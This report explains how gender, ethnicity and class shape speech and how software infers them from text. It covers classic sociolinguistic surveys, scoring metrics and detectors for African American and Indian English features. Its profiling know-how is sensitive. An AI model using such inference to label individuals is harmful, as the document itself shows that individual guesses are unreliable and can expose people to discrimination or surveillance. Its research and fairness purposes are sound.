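# Inferring gender, ethnicity and class from the way people speak and write

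## Linguistic features, personal attributes and how an inference is scored

Among people who share a language, pronunciation, grammar and word choice vary with where they come from and with their gender, ethnicity and social class. Much of this variation is regular, so a person's language contains clues about who they are. Listeners constantly act on these clues, and software can use them too. Attribute inference means using data about someone to guess a personal characteristic they have not stated. When a trained classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories) makes the guess from written text, researchers call the task author profiling.

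Suppose a passenger on a bus overhears someone say, "My brother be working nights at the hospital, so I get his girls from school," and pronounce "brother" without its final r, as "brotha". The missing r gives the passenger only weak evidence that the speaker is Black. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) counts it among the sounds of African American English (AAE), but most people in England drop the same r. When Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings of this sort on Twitter, "brotha" was the only one that was not associated with areas with many African American residents in their statistical model.

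The grammar is a better clue. In this sentence, "be working" means that the brother regularly works nights, whatever he is doing at the moment. Linguists call this the habitual "be", and it is a well-documented part of AAE. But *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) points out that speakers of Chicano English use it too.

A passenger may also draw inferences from what the sentence is about. The speaker collects nieces from school, so the passenger may guess that the speaker is a woman. The passenger may guess the family's class from the night shift, but surgeons and porters both work night shifts at hospitals, and the job belongs to the speaker's brother.

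Pronunciation, grammar and spelling are part of the form of language, while topics and disclosed facts are part of its content. If the speaker had said "My brother works nights at the hospital", the content would have been the same but the grammatical clue would be gone. *Stereotype or Personalization?* treats both form and content as implicit disclosures of ethnicity. Its examples of content are attending a historically Black college and liking golf, and its example of form is the habitual "be".

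Vocabulary can belong to both form and content, since a dialect has its own words but words also reveal topics. Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Sociolinguistics*, survey studies that found gender differences in both. In form, men used more articles and prepositions and women used more pronouns. In content, men used more technology words and women used more words about family. A classifier that simply counts words will use all of these differences. Form can also come close to stating the writer's gender outright. A Frenchman writes "je suis allé" for "I went" and a Frenchwoman writes "je suis allée", and one group of researchers improved their guesses of gender in French by looking for that construction.

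### Varieties, features and rates

A variety is any form of a language that a group shares, standard or not, such as Mainstream American English, African American English (AAE) or Indian English. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, describe AAE as systematic, rule-governed and regionally diverse, and as spoken by many African Americans but not only by them. A dialect is a variety with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, so AAE and Indian English are both dialects.

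An accent covers only pronunciation. For example, saying "dey" for "they" is part of an AAE accent, and many speakers of Indian English pronounce v and w alike. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction when sorting recordings of spoken Arabic, using "accent" for mainly phonetic differences among people who share words and grammar. The distinction matters in practice because an ordinary transcript removes most of the accent but keeps the grammar.

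A linguistic feature is one describable trait of a language variety. Leaving out "is", as in "she fun", is a feature of AAE. Putting "only" after the word it stresses, as in "I was there yesterday only", is a feature of Indian English. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (Demszky, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) lists 22 features of Indian English, including the omission of "are" in "my parents from Gujarat", which is similar to the omission of "is" in AAE. Linguists therefore think of a dialect as a set of features that tend to occur together. Speakers of a dialect differ in which of its features they use, how often and in what settings.

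The feature rate is the number of times a speaker uses a feature divided by the number of places where they could have used it. Suppose a speaker of AAE could drop "is" or "are" in 40 places in a conversation and does so in 10. The rate is 25%. Suppose a speaker of Indian English also uses a feature ten times, leaving out "a" or "the" as in "chair is black", but in a conversation with 200 places where standard English requires an article. The rate is only 5%.

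Counting the missed opportunities is laborious, so many studies count only the sentences that contain a feature. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, did this by running simple detection programs over transcribed interviews with AAE speakers. Habitual "be" appeared in about 30 of every 10,000 sentences, and negative concord, the use of several negatives for one negation ("I don't never have no problems"), in about 515. These rates depend on the subject of the conversation as well as the speaker's habits, since someone who never talks about routines has little occasion to use habitual "be". They still show how rare a feature can be even in the speech of people who use it.

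Dialect density is the total number of dialect features in a passage divided by its number of words. *Dialects in NLP* (O'Connor, 2021) reproduces figures from a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who hand-coded 150 short recordings of Black speakers. The average density was 0.19 in Princeville, North Carolina (about one feature every five words), 0.088 in Washington, DC, and 0.047 in Rochester, New York (about one every 21 words). A program that required Princeville's average density to classify a speaker as African American would miss most of the Rochester speakers.

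### From group to language, and from language to person

Sociolinguists usually know who their speakers are. They pick a feature, find its instances in a collection of recordings or texts, and see how its use varies across speakers. Masis, Neal and colleagues (2022) call this a common method of the field in *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties*. The result describes a group, for example that women use form X more than men do on average. Attribute inference instead uses language to draw a conclusion about an individual, for example that a writer is a woman because the writer uses X.

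That conclusion does not necessarily follow from the statement about the group. One finding, for example, is that women's texts contain more pronouns. Suppose the averages were 15 per 100 words for women and 14 for men, with individuals of both sexes ranging from 8 to 20. The difference between the groups would be real, but a writer who used 15 could easily be a man or a woman. Nguyen and colleagues stress that speakers also choose how to present themselves, so that a woman may in some settings play down the forms that listeners associate with women.

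Dialect is also an imperfect sign of ethnicity. Blodgett and colleagues note that some African Americans do not speak African American English (AAE) and some AAE speakers are not African American. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of software that labels emotions in text, therefore treats demographic information only as a sign that AAE use is more likely.

### How studies record gender, ethnicity and class

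Researchers need a record of the attribute to measure a group's language or check a guess about a person. The most direct way to get one is to ask people. *The Model Hears You* (2025), which tests whether AI models will name a speaker's ethnicity, uses clips from a dataset in which speakers labelled their own ethnicity using seven categories.

Blodgett and colleagues used census data to infer the demographics of Twitter users, because they could not ask millions of people. They took tweets from 2013 that carried a location and looked up the census block group each came from, an area of some 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents over all of a user's tweets, and did this for 2.8 million users. They call these averages a "rough proxy" for the demographics of the author and the neighbourhood, and do not treat them as probabilities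 of a user's race. A proxy is a measurable trait that stands in for a characteristic because the two are correlated.

Profile details are another source. Some users fill in a gender field, and some studies match first names against US government records. Class is harder to determine because people seldom state it. Researchers use the term socioeconomic status (SES) for social position as measured by income, education or occupation. Several teams have converted the occupation in a user's profile into an income or class category, but this covers only people who mention their job.

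When a profile doesn't state an attribute, an annotator can infer it from the posts. In one experiment that Nguyen and colleagues report, the pooled guesses of many people still gave the wrong gender for 16% of Twitter users. Some recent datasets use labels produced by a model instead. *SPARC* (2026), a collection of podcast speech for testing how much transcripts reveal about speakers, has no verified labels for sex, age or accent and relies on the output of two existing models. On their own benchmarks, these models reach 98.0% accuracy for sex, recorded as two categories, and 83.0% for English dialects. A score against such labels measures agreement with a model, which may make the same mistakes as the system being scored.

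### Scoring a hundred guesses

In an invented example, 20 of 100 speakers are African American. A program processes a recording of each speaker and answers whether that speaker is African American.

| | Program answers "yes" | Program answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American speakers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other speakers | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, in this case 16 plus 64 out of 100, or 80%. This is no better than the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always naming the most common category. Here that means answering "no" for all 100 speakers, which is also right for 80 of them.

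The program and the baseline still differ greatly in recall, the share of a group's members that a system finds. The program finds 16 of the 20, a recall of 80%, while the baseline finds none. Precision is the share of positive guesses that are right, and the program's is 50% (16 of 32). Precision is the measure that matters for a person whom the program has labelled African American, because it is the chance that the label is correct.

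F1 combines precision and recall into one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the invented program this gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.62. The formula is a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is. A program that answered "yes" for all 100 speakers would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2. The ordinary average of those is 0.6, which makes the program look better than it is, while the F1 is 0.33.

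Many programs produce a score for each speaker, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as "yes". Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly picked non-member, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

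The ROC-AUC can be calculated from the table by scoring "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a member and a non-member. The member scores higher in 16 × 64 = 1,024 of them, and 512 are ties, which count as half, so the ROC-AUC is (1,024 + 256) ÷ 1,600 = 0.8. If the group were rarer in the population, the ROC-AUC would stay the same but precision would fall.

The same measures are used to score detectors of linguistic features, and a detector can be highly accurate but of little use if the feature is rare. Dunlap and McCoy report that their seven detectors were between 96% and 100% accurate on a small set of hand-labelled sentences, with 99% for habitual "be". But if only 30 sentences in 10,000 contain a feature, a detector that never fired would be 99.7% accurate, and one that was 99% accurate could make 100 errors. The reported accuracies are therefore not enough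 to establish that the detectors for the rarest features work.

De Timmerman and colleagues report precision and recall instead. They asked language models whether short stretches of conversation contained any of five AAE features. With a basic prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini had an average recall of 0.92 and precision of 0.51. It caught nearly every real case, but about half of the cases it flagged were wrong.

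### Fairness tools that can also profile

Much of the software that identifies dialects was first built to address the poorer performance of other language tools on some dialects. Blodgett and colleagues assembled their collection of tweets because standard tools for identifying a text's language and analysing its grammar did worse on AAE-like text than on text associated with white speakers. To measure and narrow that gap, they first had to find such text, so they built a model that links words to ethnicity.

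Demszky and colleagues wanted their detector to help developers test software on Indian English, but warned in the same paper that it could be used to profile individuals. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, compared how well translation and speech recognition work for regional dialects. They left out dialects connected with sexuality, gender or religion because the work might put their speakers at risk.

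More recent projects state restrictions on use. *SPARC* calls the abilities it tests "inherently dual use" and discourages their use in policing or hiring. *Vox-Profile* (2025), which supplied *SPARC*'s sex and age labels, rules out individual profiling and eligibility decisions, and most of its models have a licence that forbids surveillance and discrimination.

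## How gender, ethnicity and class affect the frequency of linguistic features

Programs that infer a person's gender, ethnicity or class from their language rely on groups using linguistic features at different rates. Sociolinguists measured many of these differences by ear decades before such programs existed, and they argued about the causes. The causes matter for inference because, if speakers partly choose how often they use a feature, its frequency is a less direct clue to their group.

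### Class

The best-known measurement comes from three Manhattan department stores. New Yorkers in the early 1960s did not always pronounce the r in words like "car" and "fourth". In *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*, Labov (1972) expected that if one group of New Yorkers ranked above another socially, it would also pronounce the r more often. Because comparing lawyers with janitors would have been too easy a test, he looked for a small social difference within one line of work, among the staff of Saks Fifth Avenue, Macy's and S. Klein. In newspaper advertisements from four days in October 1962, a woman's coat cost $90 at Saks, $79.95 at Macy's and $23 at S. Klein.

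Labov posed as a customer and asked each employee for a department that he knew was on the fourth floor. When they answered "Fourth floor", he leaned forward and said "Excuse me?", and they usually repeated it more carefully. Then he walked out of sight and wrote down which r's he had heard, along with the person's sex, race, job and estimated age. He questioned 264 people in about six and a half hours. The share who pronounced at least one r was 62% at Saks, 51% at Macy's and 20% at Klein's.

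Differences among the employees, such as race, might have produced this ranking rather than the stores' prestige. Black employees made up 3% of the people Labov approached at Saks, 14% at Macy's and 25% at Klein's, and 17 of the 18 Black employees at Klein's pronounced no r. He therefore compared only white saleswomen who were native New Yorkers, and the three stores ranked in the same order, with somewhat smaller gaps. A similar difference appeared inside Saks, where 46% of staff on the crowded ground floor used some r, compared with 74% on the carpeted upper floors.

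In this study, "class" means the prestige of the workplace. Saks probably paid its sales staff less than Macy's did, and Labov did not know anyone's education or family background. He also worked from memory, without a tape recorder, and he admits that he might unconsciously have heard a doubtful r as present at Saks and absent at Klein's. The results are more believable because separate recorded interviews with a random sample of Lower East Side residents showed the same class order. Both studies even found the same odd age pattern, with younger people using r more in the top group and older people using it more in the middle one.

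Other researchers have since returned to the stores. Joy Fowler did so in 1986, using May's in place of Klein's, which had closed. She heard more r's overall and found the same ranking, according to Mental Floss's *What's With The New Yawk Accent?*. In 2009, Patrick-André Mather found that staff at Saks pronounced the r 80% of the time when saying "floor" carefully, up from about 60% in 1962, according to the linguist Jenny Cheshire's summary in Linguistics Research Digest, *Revisiting New York department stores* (2013). For *Saks vs. Macys* (2018), Guy observed 160 people in each of the two surviving stores, 54 years after Labov. The share who pronounced every r had grown 2.8-fold in both stores, and it was still higher at Saks.

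The stores have therefore kept the same order even though their rates of r have changed greatly. By 2009 Macy's staff pronounced r about as often as Saks staff had in 1962, so a rate that once suggested an upmarket store no longer did. Before the Second World War the social meaning was reversed, and New York's schools taught that dropping the r was correct, on the model of British English, and that pronouncing it was provincial.

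Peter Trudgill measured class more directly in Norwich, a city in the east of England. In 1968 he surveyed a random sample of 60 residents and sorted them into five classes by income, education, occupation, father's occupation, and type and location of home. *Sex, covert prestige and linguistic change in the urban British English of Norwich* (Trudgill, 1972) reports how often they pronounced -ing endings in the nonstandard way, as in "walkin'" for "walking", in four situations ranging from reading a word list aloud to chatting casually. The table gives the percentages.

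| Class (number of people) | Word list | Reading a passage | Formal speech | Casual speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle middle class (6) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 28 |
| Lower middle class (8) | 0 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Upper working class (16) | 5 | 15 | 74 | 87 |
| Middle working class (22) | 23 | 44 | 88 | 95 |
| Lower working class (8) | 29 | 66 | 98 | 100 |

In every situation, the rate of pronunciations like "walkin'" rises or stays the same from the top class to the bottom, but the steps are very uneven. In formal speech it jumps from 15% in the lower middle class to 74% in the upper working class, while the three working-class groups differ far less from each other. In Norwich, "walkin'" was therefore a good sign of whether someone was middle or working class, but it did not place them precisely within either. Some of the groups are also tiny, so one talkative person could change a figure a lot.

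### Ethnicity together with class

Class and ethnicity are hard to separate in American data. Labov remarks that Klein's had more Black workers because they generally got the less desirable jobs. Mather's 2009 figures allow a comparison within a store. African American staff pronounced the r about 50% of the time at Macy's, against 60% for all staff there, and a little under 70% at Saks, against 80%. Their rate rose with the store's status, as it did for staff overall. They also pronounced the r more than twice as often in "floor" as in "fourth", a larger difference than among other speakers. Mather interprets this as a way to join the city's shift towards r and still sound distinct.

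The classic survey of AAE features is Walt Wolfram's, carried out in Detroit in the late 1960s. *Three Waves of Variation Study* (Eckert, 2012), a review of the whole field, counts it among the studies that reproduced Labov's main result, that nonstandard forms grow rarer with each step up the class hierarchy. African American speakers therefore differ by class in how often they use AAE features. Wolfram also found that women spoke more standardly than men at every class level. *Socially Determined Variation in the Nasal Consonants of English in Detroit* (Riley, 1967) found that pronunciations like "walkin'" were more common among Black speakers than white ones, and also among lower-status speakers, men and teenagers. Such a pronunciation is therefore only weak evidence of a speaker's ethnicity, class, gender or age.

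Leaving out "is", as in "she fun", is much better evidence of African American English (AAE) than leaving out "are", as in "they fun". *Rappin on the Copula Coffin* (Rickford et al., 1991) notes that white working-class speakers from places as far apart as Mississippi, New York and Palo Alto sometimes leave out "are" but rarely or never leave out "is". Speakers of vernacular AAE can leave out "is" in 80% or more of the places where it could occur.

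Leaving out "is" is a better clue to ethnicity than leaving out "are", but it is less common. *African American Vernacular English in California* (Rickford, 2015) gives combined counts for two speakers, Rita and Esther, who left out "are" in 39 of 70 possible places (56%) and "is" in 32 of 121 (26%). They dropped the verb 41% of the time after a pronoun, as in "she fun", and 23% of the time after other subjects. Two people with identical habits could therefore have different overall rates if one used more pronouns as subjects.

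Reported rates of AAE features are high partly because of whom linguists chose to record. Weldon writes in *Middle-Class African American English* that they concentrated on the most marginalised speakers. They had good reason to, since they wanted to show that a stigmatised way of speaking follows rules and to counter myths about it. But middle-class African Americans got much less attention as a result, and rates measured among working-class speakers are a poor estimate of middle-class rates.

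### Gender

Trudgill's Norwich paper opens with a finding from several American studies that women use standard forms more often than men of the same age, education and class. In Norwich, he compared the two sexes across five classes and four situations, and men said "walkin'" instead of "walking" at least as often as women in 17 of the 20 comparisons. In formal speech, upper-working-class men used "walkin'" 81% of the time and the women 68%. This 13-point gap is small compared with the 59 points between the upper working class and the lower middle class, so "walkin'" was a stronger indicator of class than of gender in Norwich.

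Trudgill offered two explanations, both of which he called speculative. The first was that women's social position was less secure than men's, and that society judged men by their jobs and earnings but many women by how they appeared, so speech mattered more to women as a signal of status. The second was that working-class speech sounds masculine, and that men privately value it even while they call it bad English. He called this hidden approval "covert prestige".

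Trudgill had some evidence for covert prestige. About half of his informants listened to different pronunciations of a word and marked the one they normally used, and he compared their answers with their casual speech. For the vowel in "road", 54% of the men claimed a less prestigious pronunciation than the one they really used and 12% claimed a more prestigious one, compared with 18% and 25% of the women. For the vowel in "ear", 68% of the women claimed a more prestigious pronunciation than they used. Middle-class men understated the prestige of their speech about as much as working-class men did, so the attitude seems to have been linked more to gender than to class. Only some 30 people took the test, so the exact percentages mean little, but the contrast between the sexes is wide.

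Other scholars have found the status explanation less convincing. Eckert points out that it had little independent evidence and made gender a side effect of class. Gordon (1997) reviews several alternatives, including the idea that women adopt prestige forms because they know they can gain more from them economically than men can.

Women do not always speak more conservatively than men. The pattern holds best for stable features, where a community has had the same two forms for generations, as with "walking" and "walkin'". When a sound is changing, women are often ahead of men, and the new form may not be the standard one. Eckert cites American studies in which women led sound changes. She also describes Labov's later work, which found that the gender gap in some features reverses with class: upper-middle-class women were more standard than the men of their class, while working-class women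 were less standard than working-class men.

In Trudgill's Norwich data, women did not always speak more standardly than men. Young working-class men led a change in the vowel of "tell" and "bell" away from the standard, and boys of 10 to 19 from the middle working class used the newest form every time in casual speech. The vowel in "top" and "dog" was moving towards the standard. Middle-class women took the new vowel from the prestige accent, and working-class men picked it up from the speech of neighbouring Suffolk and the counties around London. This left working-class women as the main users of the old Norwich vowel, which they used more than working-class men in 10 of 12 comparisons. Guessing that the more standard speaker was a woman would have failed for this vowel in most of the city.

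Some researchers explain gender differences in language change by what women and men stand to gain from a particular change. Eckert describes two studies of farming communities, in Spain and Austria, where women led the move towards the national language and men resisted it. She attributes this to farm life being especially unattractive to women, while men had more of a stake in it. More broadly, she suggests that if gender has any uniform effect, it is that women make more use of linguistic variation to mark social differences of all sorts.

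### French tweets and the incomes of neighbourhoods

These surveys ranged from two speakers to a few hundred. In *Socioeconomic Dependencies of Linguistic Patterns in Twitter*, Levy Abitbol, Karsai and colleagues (2018) looked for the same kind of pattern in 170 million tweets that 2.5 million users posted in French between 2014 and 2017.

They measured two grammatical features. Standard French puts negative words on both sides of the verb, as in "je ne fume pas" ("I do not smoke"), but in conversation people often drop the "ne" and say "je fume pas". The other feature is the silent s or x that French nouns and adjectives usually add in the plural. It exists only in writing, and leaving it off is the most common spelling error among French adults. The team removed retweets, links, hashtags and punctuation, then used regular expressions (search patterns for text) to find the standard and nonstandard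 versions of each feature. Each user's score was the feature rate of the standard form. They also measured vocabulary by dividing the number of different words a person used by their number of tweets.

Twitter does not record income, so the team used location instead. About 2% of the tweets carried some location data, of which they kept only those with exact GPS coordinates. They removed any point that occurred more than 500 times, because so many people were unlikely to have tweeted from the same few square metres by chance. They treated each user's most frequent location as home, which gave them 110,369 people in France. The French statistics office publishes estimates, based on 2010 tax returns, of average income, the share of home-owners and population density for squares of 200 by 200 metres. The team assigned each user the values of the nearest square within a kilometre.

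To test for a link, the team sorted users into 20 to 50 bands by income, averaged the language scores within each band, and fitted a straight line through the averages. They did the same for home ownership and density. The table gives R², the share of the variation between the averages that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1.

| Language measure | Income | Home ownership | Population density |
|---|---|---|---|
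| Standard negation | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Standard plurals | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

People in higher-status areas used more standard forms and more varied words, but the link between income and the dropped "ne" is weak. Both grammatical features correlate most strongly with population density, and Levy Abitbol and colleagues count low density as a sign of high status. Yet density was almost unrelated to income in the census squares and unrelated among the Twitter users. The strongest correlations in the table may therefore have more to do with city life than with class.

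R² also does not measure how much language differs between rich and poor areas. The team describe the variation in the language measures as limited, and they warn that the correlations hold only for averages, because individual users vary so much that the pattern largely disappears. Suppose, for example, that the share of standard negatives rises steadily from 60% in the poorest band to 64% in the richest, while individuals typically differ from their band's average by 20 points. With thousands of users in each band, the averages would lie almost exactly on a line and R² would be close to 1. But income would account for less than 1% of the variation between individual users.

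Users in the south also wrote more standard language than users in the north, on all three measures. Within greater Paris, users in the centre wrote more standard language than those in the suburbs, which fits the large differences in wealth between districts. In a model that included both location and income, location had the stronger effect across the country, though income could still matter locally. A program that took nonstandard spelling as a sign of low income would tend to underestimate the incomes of northerners.

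Standard forms were also more common on Twitter by day than at night. The team attributes this to different people being online, as users active by day lived in richer areas on average. Hour by hour through the week, the average income of active users correlated with the rate of standard negation at 0.62 and with the rate of standard plurals at 0.67. These correlations fit that explanation well, though people relaxing their language in the evening could also add to the effect. Comparing the same users' tweets by day and by night would test this directly.

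### Variation within one speaker

Individuals change how often they use a linguistic feature from one situation to another. In Trudgill's table, upper-working-class people in Norwich used forms like "walkin'" 5% of the time when reading out a list of words and 87% of the time in casual conversation. The middle middle class used them 28% of the time in casual conversation. Someone who compared a working-class speaker reading the list with a middle-class speaker chatting would therefore get their classes the wrong way round.

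Labov argued that people who monitor their speech move towards the form they think correct. He said "Excuse me?" to department store staff to make them repeat their answer more carefully. At Saks the repetition barely changed how often staff pronounced the r in "floor", from 63% to 64%. At Macy's it rose from 44% to 61%, and at Klein's from 8% to 18%. Labov took the increase at Macy's as a sign of insecurity, because its staff were aiming at a norm they didn't usually follow. In his Lower East Side interviews, the lower middle class used more r than the class above it in the most formal styles.

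This creates a problem for research, because an interview is a formal situation. Linguists want to know how people talk when nobody is observing them, but they can usually find out only by observing. Labov called this the Observer's Paradox. The department-store study was one way around it, since the staff didn't know that anyone was studying their speech. In most recordings the speakers do know, so they probably use nonstandard features less often than they do at home.

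Speakers may also change how often they use a feature depending on the listener. *A Department Store Study for the 21st Century* (Eberhardt and Downs, 2013) examined five consultants at a Manhattan bridal shop who appeared on the reality show *Say Yes to the Dress*. The brides stated budgets from $1,000 to unlimited, and the consultants' use of r differed significantly between three budget groups. *NYC rhoticity*, a Language Log post on the study, judges the effect much smaller than the one in Labov's stores. It suggests this is because Saks and Klein's selected or trained staff with different habits, whereas each consultant was adjusting her own. According to a commenter on the post who had read the study, three of the five consultants dropped more r's with customers who dropped theirs, and the other two did the opposite.

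Mood, role and topic also affect how people speak. Eckert found that pre-adolescents shifted certain vowels one way when expressing positive feelings and the other way when expressing negative ones. She also describes a medical student, Heath, whom the linguist Robert Podesva recorded at work and at a barbecue. Heath pronounced many of his t's crisply in the clinic. He did so less often with his friends, but the puff of air lasted longer, as if he were parodying a prim schoolteacher. Counting his crisp t's would show the difference in frequency but not the longer puff of air that suggests parody.

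### From class as a cause to features as a resource

Eckert sorts this research into three waves, which differ in how researchers interpret the rate at which people use a feature. The first wave consists of surveys by Labov, Trudgill, Wolfram and others, who chose speakers to fill categories such as class, sex and ethnicity and counted features in recorded interviews. They held that everyone first learns a vernacular, which is their most automatic way of speaking, and that class determines how much standard language a person encounters. In this view, speakers' only choice is to correct themselves when they are paying attention.

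The speakers who lead in new sounds tend to come from the upper working class and lower middle class, the groups most involved in local life. In the United States, the leading age group is adolescents, who have already had years of schooling. If people used nonstandard speech simply because nobody had taught them otherwise, the poorest should use it most and lead in new sounds. Instead, the leaders seemed to gain something from using the local forms.

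Second-wave researchers lived alongside speakers to find out what shaped their speech. In Belfast, Lesley Milroy found that working-class people, especially women, used more local forms when their networks of friends, relatives and workmates were more closely knit. The French Twitter data show a loosely similar pattern. Users who had mentioned each other wrote more alike than strangers did, even strangers from the same income group.

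Eckert found sharper evidence in her own work in the high schools of suburban Detroit, where students divided themselves into "jocks", who built their lives around school activities and planned on college, and "burnouts", who looked to the neighbourhood and the city. Jocks came mostly from the upper half of the local class scale and burnouts from the lower half, but enough students crossed over for her to compare the influence of their parents' class with that of their own group. For the sound changes spreading out from Detroit, the student's group predicted speech but the parents' class did not. The use of double negatives followed both the group and the mother's education. A small set of burnout girls who prided themselves on being the wildest used urban forms more than anyone else, including all the boys.

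Emma Moore's study of a group of rebellious girls at a school in Bolton, in the north of England, weakens the idea that childhood class leaves a fixed mark on speech. Some of the girls split off into a wilder set, and their use of forms like "I were drunk" rose from 25% to 48% within a year, while the rate among the rest of the group stayed roughly the same.

The third wave, to which Eckert belongs, starts from cases like these. It holds that features carry associations such as toughness, education or local loyalty, rather than marking categories directly, and that people combine them into a style, much as they do with clothes. Qing Zhang's study of young managers in Beijing is one of Eckert's main examples. Those in foreign-owned financial firms had adopted a way of pronouncing tones from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and used fewer of the r-like endings for which Beijing is famous. Managers in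 state-owned firms never used the imported tone. Both groups were professionals in the same line of business, but they differed in whether they wanted to sound cosmopolitan.

Third-wave studies can explain facts that first-wave studies could not easily account for, but most of them look closely at a few speakers in one place, so they cannot show how common such self-styling is across a population. The regularities that Labov and Trudgill found still need explaining. If people were free to choose any style, it would be strange for the Manhattan stores to keep the same order for half a century. One way to reconcile these regularities with personal choice is that class limits which styles a person encounters, needs and can use convincingly, and people choose among those.

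Listeners' associations also depend on who is speaking. Kathryn Campbell-Kibler played people recordings with "walking" and with "walkin'". Listeners linked "walking" to education and intelligence, but it struck them as pretentious from someone they thought was southern. When they thought a speaker was northern, "walkin'" seemed like a put-on folksy manner.

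## Detecting dialect features automatically

Labov counted r's by ear, and sociolinguists have mostly counted grammatical features by reading transcripts and marking each one, which is slow. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether the chatbot answers people in their own variety of English. Two reviewers read about 50 messages in each of ten varieties, along with the replies, and looked for ten features per variety. The replies kept 78% of the features of Standard American English and 3% of those of African American English (AAE). Masis and colleagues had 152,069 utterances from interviews with AAE speakers, far too many to mark by hand. Software can count at that scale if it can recognise the features, and the counts can then also help to guess who is speaking.

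A feature detector takes a sentence and gives a yes or no, or a score, for one feature. Linguists supply the list of features, for example in the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, which, according to *Trans-EnV* (2025), covers 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties and grades how widespread each feature is. Varieties share many features, so detecting one does not necessarily identify the variety. According to atlas figures cited in *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (Porwal, Rozet and colleagues, 2025), 27% of English varieties have the habitual "be" and 81% have multiple negation. The detectors in this section work on written text or transcripts, not on sound.

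### Text patterns

The simplest detectors are regular expressions, like the search patterns that found dropped negatives in French tweets. In 2020, Demszky and colleagues wanted to detect 22 features of Indian English but could write such patterns for only five. Their pattern for the feature in "I was there yesterday only" is just the word "only". It also matches "they are only stuck with their books", where "only" has its standard use. They had no pattern for the missing article in "chair is black", because a pattern needs some text to match.

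Patterns can also refer to parts of speech. A pronoun followed directly by "a" or "the", as in "he a teacher", suggests a missing "is". But software must first label each word as a pronoun, noun and so on, and these labels are unreliable for nonstandard dialects. In 2026, Dunlap and McCoy still used hand-written rules with grammatical labels to detect AAE features.

Rules can work well for some features. Porwal and colleagues wrote one for multiple negation, as in "I ain't step on no dog". It looks for two negative words in the same clause, treating punctuation and conjunctions as clause boundaries. In a test on 198 sentences, the rule found every case and produced one false positive, for an F1 of 0.99. But 162 of the sentences contained the feature, so answering "yes" for every sentence would have been 82% accurate. The team also wrote the rule after studying patterns in their annotated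 interviews, and they warn that it could do worse on more varied speech.

### Why "the chair is black" teaches more than a random sentence

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a hand-written rule, so what it learns depends heavily on which examples it gets. Suppose it must learn to detect missing articles and its positive example is "chair is black". If the negative example is a random sentence, such as "we reached Bombay late last night", the two differ in length, tense, topic and every word. The classifier could tell them apart by learning that sentences about furniture have the feature. If the negative example is "the chair is black", only the article differs, so the classifier cannot use topic to tell them apart.

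Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. The negative example also shows a place where a speaker could have left out the article but did not. The sentence about Bombay has no place for an article, so it contains no information about that choice.

Demszky and colleagues wrote about five pairs for each of their 22 features and used the pairs to adjust BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Examples of one feature also served as negative examples of others. For instance, "I was there yesterday only" is a positive example of one feature and a negative example of the missing-article feature.

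The researchers tested the detectors on transcripts of Indian conversations in which the linguist Claudia Lange had marked ten features. Detectors trained on the pairs had an average ROC-AUC of 0.848 across the ten features, compared with 0.842 for detectors trained on 9,392 of Lange's labelled utterances. When the researchers trained on ordinary utterances with as many positive and negative examples per feature as the pairs had, the average was 0.790. This last comparison is the best evidence for the pairs, because it holds the amount of data constant.

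ROC-AUC makes detectors of rare features look better than they are. Speakers left out "is" or "are" in only 71 of Lange's 19,059 utterances, and the detector trained on pairs had a ROC-AUC of 0.746 for this feature but an average precision of 0.036. Average precision is the precision at each point where the detector finds another true case, averaged over all the true cases. Someone searching the transcripts with this detector would have to read dozens of false alarms for each real case. Training on the thousands of labelled utterances also gave a higher average precision than training on pairs, 0.392 to 0.269 across the ten features. Minimal pairs take less work to produce than labelled data, which most dialects lack, but they do not fully replace it.

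Features in which a word is left out were among the hardest to detect. In a smaller test of 18 features, the detector scored 0.991 for "and all", as in "she did her schooling and all", but 0.658 for missing articles, as in "chair is black", and 0.648 for missing prepositions, as in "I went another school". It scored 0.563 for missing objects, as in "she doesn't like", which is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. That score is shaky because the test contained only 14 missing objects, but it contained 59 missing articles. Unneeded articles, as in "she has a business experience", and plurals such as "musics" both scored 0.465, which is worse than guessing.

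Conversation contains many fragments that look as if a word has been left out. For example, the detector wrongly reported a missing "is" or "are" in "Not in the class". The team had also removed punctuation, because automatic transcripts often lack it. This turned three short sentences about someone's daughters into "Both girls I have never left them alone till now", which resembles an Indian English construction.

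### Better negative examples

A single standard rewrite shows a classifier only one way a sentence can lack a feature. For the AAE sentence "He on the five dollar bill", the rewrite is "He is on the five dollar bill". A classifier that saw only this pair might learn that any sentence without "is" has the feature. Masis and colleagues therefore added near misses, such as "on the five dollar bill", which lacks the feature because it has no subject, even though it also has no "is".

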